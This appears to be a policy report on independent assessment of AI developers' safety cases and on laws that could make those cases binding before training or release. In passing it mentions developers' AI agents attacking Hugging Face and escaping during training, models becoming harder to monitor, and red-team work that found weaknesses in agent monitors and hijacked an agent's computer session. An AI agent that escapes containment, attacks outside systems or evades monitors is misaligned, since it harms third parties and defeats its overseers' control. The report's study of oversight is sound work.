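METR has also tested some safeguards itself. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system, with a similar result. Both companies rely on monitoring to argue that they would catch a misbehaving model, so these weaknesses are evidence against part of their safety cases. The companies can fix the weaknesses that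 outsiders find, but three weeks of testing is too short to conclude that no others remain.

Public bodies have found flaws this way too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its experts combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and about half the time this let them take over the computer session the agent was using.

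Investigating an incident after it has happened is harder. Two METR employees and Greenblatt examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, which first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three people each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day could read fewer than 9,000 messages in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

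### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November agreements give outsiders more time. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to add about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models as they work.

| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
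|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It may speak only with approved employees |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
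| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing its scope.

Apollo's task is the closest to checking a safety case, because it starts from claims that evidence could disprove. Mowshowitz's account in thezvi quotes four:

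- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To test the first claim, Apollo needs to see what the training rewarded. OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and data, results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards, and access to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

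The claim about internal use is harder to check because it covers everything the models did. Suppose agents inside OpenAI completed a million tasks and attempted subversion in 100 of them. An assessor who read 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of seeing an attempt. Apollo therefore needs tools to search all the records, and some assurance that the records are complete.

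OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can't do either just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to evidence from employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but might not learn that the monitor was switched off.

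An employee outside the approved list can't discuss concerns with Apollo in private either, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps Apollo find experts but not employees who are afraid to be identified. The dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made more employees afraid.

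### The pledge of employee-like access

Sam Altman had promised more on 12 September. Responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic, he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. She considers those conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

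Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, even though Altman had made his promise by then. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it quotes come from OpenAI and the assessors.

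OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. One of its managers said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The November agreements fall well short of that, though an assessor with a narrow question may not need everything an employee can see.

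By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing even the narrower terms. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo will have little basis for judging whether models misbehaved during internal use.

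Less public detail is available about what Anthropic has done on its own pledge. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei's second essay describes steps the company has taken on its own towards the legislation he wants. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. But METR was already doing such reviews before September, so these reviews don't show that Anthropic has started giving outsiders employee-like access.

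### Who pays, who publishes and who can end the access

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter in September on what would make embedded evaluations credible. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and not be owned by a frontier AI company or have other significant business with one.

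Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered all its outside assessors payment that never depended on their results, and that some declined it. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like a contract for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence, but its task would still be mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

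Rules on publication have improved. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. In June 2026, METR (2026) still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November terms, Transluce controls its report, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models. The ban is a serious limit because a company's most capable models may be the ones it hasn't released. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted findings.

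Companies still control access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. In an earlier METR pilot, companies could leave at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and nobody would announce their departure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

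An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still hesitate to criticise it, because the company could choose not to invite the evaluator back. Offshore operators also choose their verifiers, and pay them, but the law requires operators to have one.

### Public bodies and a nuclear regulator

A public body with its own budget would depend less on the companies. In 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and a budget of about $950 million. The United States had 94 commercial power reactors, which works out to about 30 people and $10 million per reactor, although some staff oversee hospitals, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. Britain's ONR has roughly 700 staff and spends about £100 million a year, most of which it recovers from the companies it regulates.

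Government AI testing programs have been smaller. In 2024 Congress made up to $10 million available for the institute that became CAISI, and the European Commission planned a staff of about 140 for its AI Office, only some of whom would work on frontier models. Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year. These figures predate the incidents of 2026 and may have changed since.

AISI's budget is not far below ONR's, and there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so access may be a bigger obstacle in Britain than money. An ONR inspector can demand a company's records and keep a plant shut until the company provides them, while CAISI and AISI have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. Reviewers of AI safety cases also have less time, because a developer may release several models in a year, whereas a reactor design stays much the same for decades.

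When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a problem with the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. The most important evidence about the final version therefore came from OpenAI, which wanted to release it.

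### What still rests on the developer's word

Outsiders can now check the reasoning in a risk report if the developer shares the full text. They can test released models and, when a company allows it, selected unreleased ones. They have found weaknesses in a company's monitoring within three weeks. Apollo and METR may soon be able to check some claims about how training affected a model.

Claims about a company's daily conduct are harder to check. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four November assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider can read OpenAI's rule that each training run needs a dissent and senior leaders' approval, but has to take the company's word that the dissenter was free to object and that the leaders read the objection. Outsiders also have to trust that the incident log is complete, that every internal agent was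 monitored, and that the tested version is the one in use.

Short visits are a poor way to check such claims, because a safeguard that works in December could be switched off in February. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. These would cover alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the controls on what those agents can access. But with continuous access, more people could leak or lose a company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having assessors work on the developer's premises and computers, as Transluce's will, reduces that risk.

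## What law can compel now and what an enforceable requirement would need

Outside assessors have so far worked only at a company's invitation, but governments can now compel developers to do some things. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But no European or American law requires a developer to have a regulator accept its safety case before it trains or releases a frontier model.

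### Europe's model reports

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Article 55 requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Commission counts loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among these risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 doesn't explicitly require a provider to argue that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable.

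A voluntary Code of Practice adds that step. Companies that sign it agree to send a safety and security model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by about the time they release a model. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Code and with California law. In it, the company promises to document both the justification and these conditions, and not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it enough.

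Such a report is close to a safety case, since it contains an argument and some of the ways the argument could fail. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. A company that hasn't signed the Code can find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

The Commission's powers are much stronger once a model is on the market. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, and it is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer to a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct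 its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission's power over training is less clear. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that stage. But Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view, a court may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

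### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate for release or extensive internal use.

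The law doesn't set those thresholds, so a company can comply with a lenient framework. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In British nuclear regulation, by contrast, a company can't change an arrangement ONR has approved without ONR's agreement.

Under California law, a large developer must publish a report that includes its assessment of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to The National Law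 Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

SB 53 requires companies to disclose information and keep their published promises, but it does not require them to get approval. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development.

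California already has a stricter rule for companion chatbots that children can use. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" one, the operator must assess the risks and document measures that reasonably mitigate them, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The operator doesn't need the state's approval either, but the law sets a standard for the safeguards, while SB 53 lets developers set their own.

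New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's, so New York will require disclosure and incident reports but no approval. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The audits do not assess whether the models are safe enough.

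Two California bills concern the people who would assess AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. Both bills could help create a profession of AI assessors, but neither would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

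### Enforcement by early December

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some were about safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to *KI-Angriffe*.

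The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk describes urged the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

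Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. There were no reports of fines or recalls over these incidents, or of any enforcement of SB 53.

### The missing parts

The nuclear and offshore systems had seven parts that together made a safety case binding. Europe has versions of more of these parts than California does, but neither requires a developer to stop and wait at any point.

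| Part | European Union | California | What a binding safety case would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risk, with a written justification from the Code's signatories | Publish a framework and follow it | An adequate case for each major stage of training and use |
| Gate | None | None | No start until a regulator accepts the case |
| Standard of acceptance | The company decides what is acceptable | The company sets its own thresholds | A standard set in law or by a regulator |
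| Inspection | Requests for information and evaluations by the AI Office | Reports to the state, but no dedicated inspectors | Routine access to records and unreleased models |
| Control of changes | Signatories update their reports | A new report for a substantially modified model | Consent before important changes |
| Power to stop | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No power in SB 53 to halt a model | A power that clearly covers training and internal use |
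| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalties for starting without acceptance or departing from the case |

Adding a gate to either system would also require a standard for tolerable risk set outside the company, because a regulator that had to accept whatever risk the company considered tolerable could only check the paperwork. Enforcing that standard would require inspectors who can find out whether the evidence is true.

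### When the duty begins

A developer needs to know before it starts a training run whether it must submit a safety case. The amount of computing is a practical trigger because the developer plans it in advance. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a similar trigger to require that developers have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down in place before initial training began.

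A compute threshold alone can't determine when a company owes its next safety case. SB 53 counts later reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, so once a model passes the threshold, every further run on it does too. Requiring a new case for every run would leave the regulator reviewing large numbers of minor experiments, but requiring only one case per model would let the company make very large changes without review.

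A law could instead apply its threshold to the total training since the last accepted case. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the law requires a new case before further training adds 10%, or 2 × 10²⁵. Four reinforcement learning runs of 6 × 10²⁴ each would add 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the company would need a new case before the fourth run. Counted separately, none of the runs would reach the threshold.

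Some short runs would still need a safety case because of what the model can reach during training. A run that gives a model live internet access for the first time could be more dangerous than a much larger run in a closed system. The law could therefore require a case when a run passes the computing threshold or weakens containment. The company would have to submit its first case before pretraining and extend it at later stages.

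### The standard of proof

The law has to state both how much risk is acceptable and how sure the regulator must be that the risk is no higher. In most civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, which is a poor standard for catastrophic risk.

Suppose a company claims that a run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The regulator thinks there is a 51% chance that the claim is right and a 49% chance that the true risk is one in 100:

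0.51 × 0.0001 + 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005

The company has shown that its claim is more likely true than not, but the overall risk, including the chance that its argument is wrong, is about one in 200, or 50 times what it claimed. The regulator should judge this overall risk.

Since experts would often have to guess those probabilities, a statute shouldn't rely on a single number. It could require the regulator to refuse consent unless satisfied that the risk is tolerable and that no reasonably practicable precaution remains to be taken. Published guidance could require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, and evidence of containment for any ability that nobody can test.

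A court could review whether the regulator had followed the law and considered the evidence, without deciding for itself whether the model is safe. The regulator would also have to publish reasons for refusing, so that other developers could learn what evidence it wanted.

### Changes that need a new case

California's term "substantially modified" is open to dispute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have a more precise test, though for a different question: when a company that alters someone else's model becomes legally responsible as a provider. As a guide, this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The test is easy to apply, but removing a model's refusals can take much less training, and giving a model new tools may take none.

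A better test would give legal force to the conditions that would undermine a company's safety justification. Companies already have to list these conditions in European model reports. A law could forbid a company to proceed when one of them occurs, unless it gets consent to a revised safety case.

For example, a company might argue that its internal agents are safe because they can't reach the internet and a monitor reads all their actions. Rewording the agents' instructions would only need a note in the company's records, but connecting the agents to employees' messages would need consent, because someone could then send the agents instructions from outside.

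Companies would be tempted to list few conditions, so the regulator would need to approve the list along with the safety case. It would also have to inspect how companies classify their changes, as regulators do at nuclear sites.

### Deadlines that developers can work with

Existing laws avoid regulatory delay by letting the company go ahead without waiting for the regulator's answer. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. A law that requires permission first needs a deadline for the regulator's decision, but the company shouldn't be able to start just because the regulator has missed it.

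One solution is to treat a regulator's failure to decide on time as a refusal that the company can challenge in court. The regulator would have a fixed period, such as 60 days for a new kind of run and ten for a small revision. The period would pause while the company answered questions, but the regulator would have to ask most of them early. If the regulator missed the deadline, a judge could order it to decide within days and would not have to assess the safety case.

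Regulators could also save time by accepting a single case for a whole programme of runs. The case might cover six months of reinforcement learning, up to a stated amount of computing, on servers with no internet connection and with specified monitors working. Researchers could change individual experiments within those limits without seeking approval again. Offshore operators likewise run a platform from day to day under an accepted case, without needing a new one for each shift. The limits would have to be strict enough that the last run in the programme was still safe.

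### Stopping a run already under way

Europe's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model were designed for models on the market. They may be of little use against a training run inside an American data centre.

A backbench amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would deal with emergencies more directly. Regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to fix the problem and add monitoring before restarting, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government had not endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported it in May.

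The amendment would give operators as much notice as possible and a chance to go to the High Court. That could be dangerous if the order had no effect until the court ruled. British workplace safety law already handles this better. Inspectors can issue a prohibition notice that stops dangerous work at once, and an appeal doesn't suspend the notice unless the tribunal agrees.

An AI law could use the same procedure. It should also let the regulator order a smaller intervention, such as disconnecting a model from the internet, because an official who can only close a whole data centre may hesitate too long. The company would save a checkpoint before stopping if it could do so safely. It could then resume from the checkpoint with the regulator's consent, so most pauses would delay the company without losing its completed work.

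Without such a law, a government has to rely on a court. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails, according to thezvi. Some commentators doubted that the request would survive a free speech challenge. Even if it did, a judge would have to decide on short notice a question that a regulator with inspectors inside the company could have examined for months.

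### False and careless cases

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is only 0.002% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 3%.

If every mistaken safety case were a crime, the people writing them would make vaguer claims and leave out their doubts, since a recorded doubt could later be used against them. British peers faced part of this problem in March, when they voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing whether it could help terrorists. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports a minister's objection that people could be convicted without intent or knowledge.

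A law on safety cases could distinguish between three kinds of failure:

- Starting without an accepted case, or breaking its limits, would be an offence whether or not the case was sound.
- Knowingly or recklessly misleading the regulator would be a serious crime, including by leaving out a test result that contradicts the argument.
- An honest but careless case would lead to refusal, or to a civil fine if the company had already relied on it.

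A company that found its own mistake and reported it quickly would face a lower penalty. Without that reduction, it would have a reason to stay quiet about a problem such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

A named executive should also sign the case. American executives already certify their companies' financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. OpenAI's guidelines make leaders answerable inside the company for their training cases, so a legally required signature would build on an existing role. The executive would need to certify the evidence and the search for problems, because nobody can honestly guarantee that a new model will be safe.

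### Foreign developers and published weights

Europe can regulate foreign companies because they want European customers. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, but a developer can keep its newest model out of Europe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented a model from escaping during training.

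On 19 October the British government proposed its own new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes it, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. On her reading, a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the developer had published the weights. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. The details would come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Neither account describes a duty to get approval before training.

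Foreign governments may also struggle to get access. The Trump administration temporarily stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain's AISI had resumed testing by 12 October. Britain could pass a law to fine developers that refused access, but it couldn't force the US government to allow that access.

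The country where training takes place is therefore in by far the strongest position, because it can inspect the data centre, question the staff and cut the power. Other countries could agree to accept its decisions if it shared the evidence behind them, much as aviation regulators rely partly on each other's certificates. They would still need the right to refuse a model in their own territory, since the training country's regulator might be under pressure to help its own companies.

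The safety case for an openly released model would have to be accepted before the model was published, and it would have to remain sound even if users removed the safeguards and trained the model further. A foreign developer could still publish the weights from abroad without meeting the requirement. A government could then stop companies on its territory from hosting or selling the model, but it would have little power over private copies.

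### State laws and Congress

The most important AI developers are American, and President Trump has tried to discourage their home states from regulating them. In December 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a uniform national policy. California's SB 53 took effect anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or persuade Congress to override it.

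Congress could improve safety by replacing several inconsistent state laws with one strong approval system. But if it replaced them with only a duty to publish reports, it could prevent California from requiring anything stricter. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, or by overriding state rules only once a federal regulator can take over.

Wiblin thinks that after the Democrats' gains in November, an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but he sees little prospect yet of Congress overriding a veto of strong rules. Some measures could still become law as part of bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

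### Joint standards and antitrust law

AI companies could agree on common rules sooner than Congress could, but competition law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The companies that cooperate on safety also compete for customers, and an agreed test can affect which models reach the market and when, as aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026.

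Sharing a description of a new jailbreak is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to delay a product. Suppose three developers promise not to start their next large training runs until all three pass a monitoring test. The agreement might prevent an accident, but it would also let the slowest company hold back the other two. A customer could argue that the developers had used safety as an excuse to avoid competing. If a law required the same test, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals.

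In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt the sharing of threat information from antitrust law, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The exemption would not cover a joint decision to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Critics also worry that rules written by the largest developers would keep out smaller ones. A safety case that cost $5 million to prepare would use up 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

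OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but later planned to set up the body themselves. They hope to form it by early 2027.

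FINRA, which regulates brokers, has power because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Without a similar law, the AI body could expel a member that ignored its standards, but the company could keep training models.

Congress could give the body that power by making it unlawful to start a covered run without the body's approval. A government agency would then need to approve the body's standards and be able to overrule its decisions. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board shows the risk of weak supervision at state level. Practising dentists controlled the board, which had tried to stop other businesses from whitening teeth. The court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it.

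An AI standards body would have a similar conflict of interest if OpenAI could vote on whether Google's next model may be trained. Its reviewers would also see secret model designs and training plans. Developers could help write the technical standards, but independent staff would need to judge each safety case and keep it from rivals.
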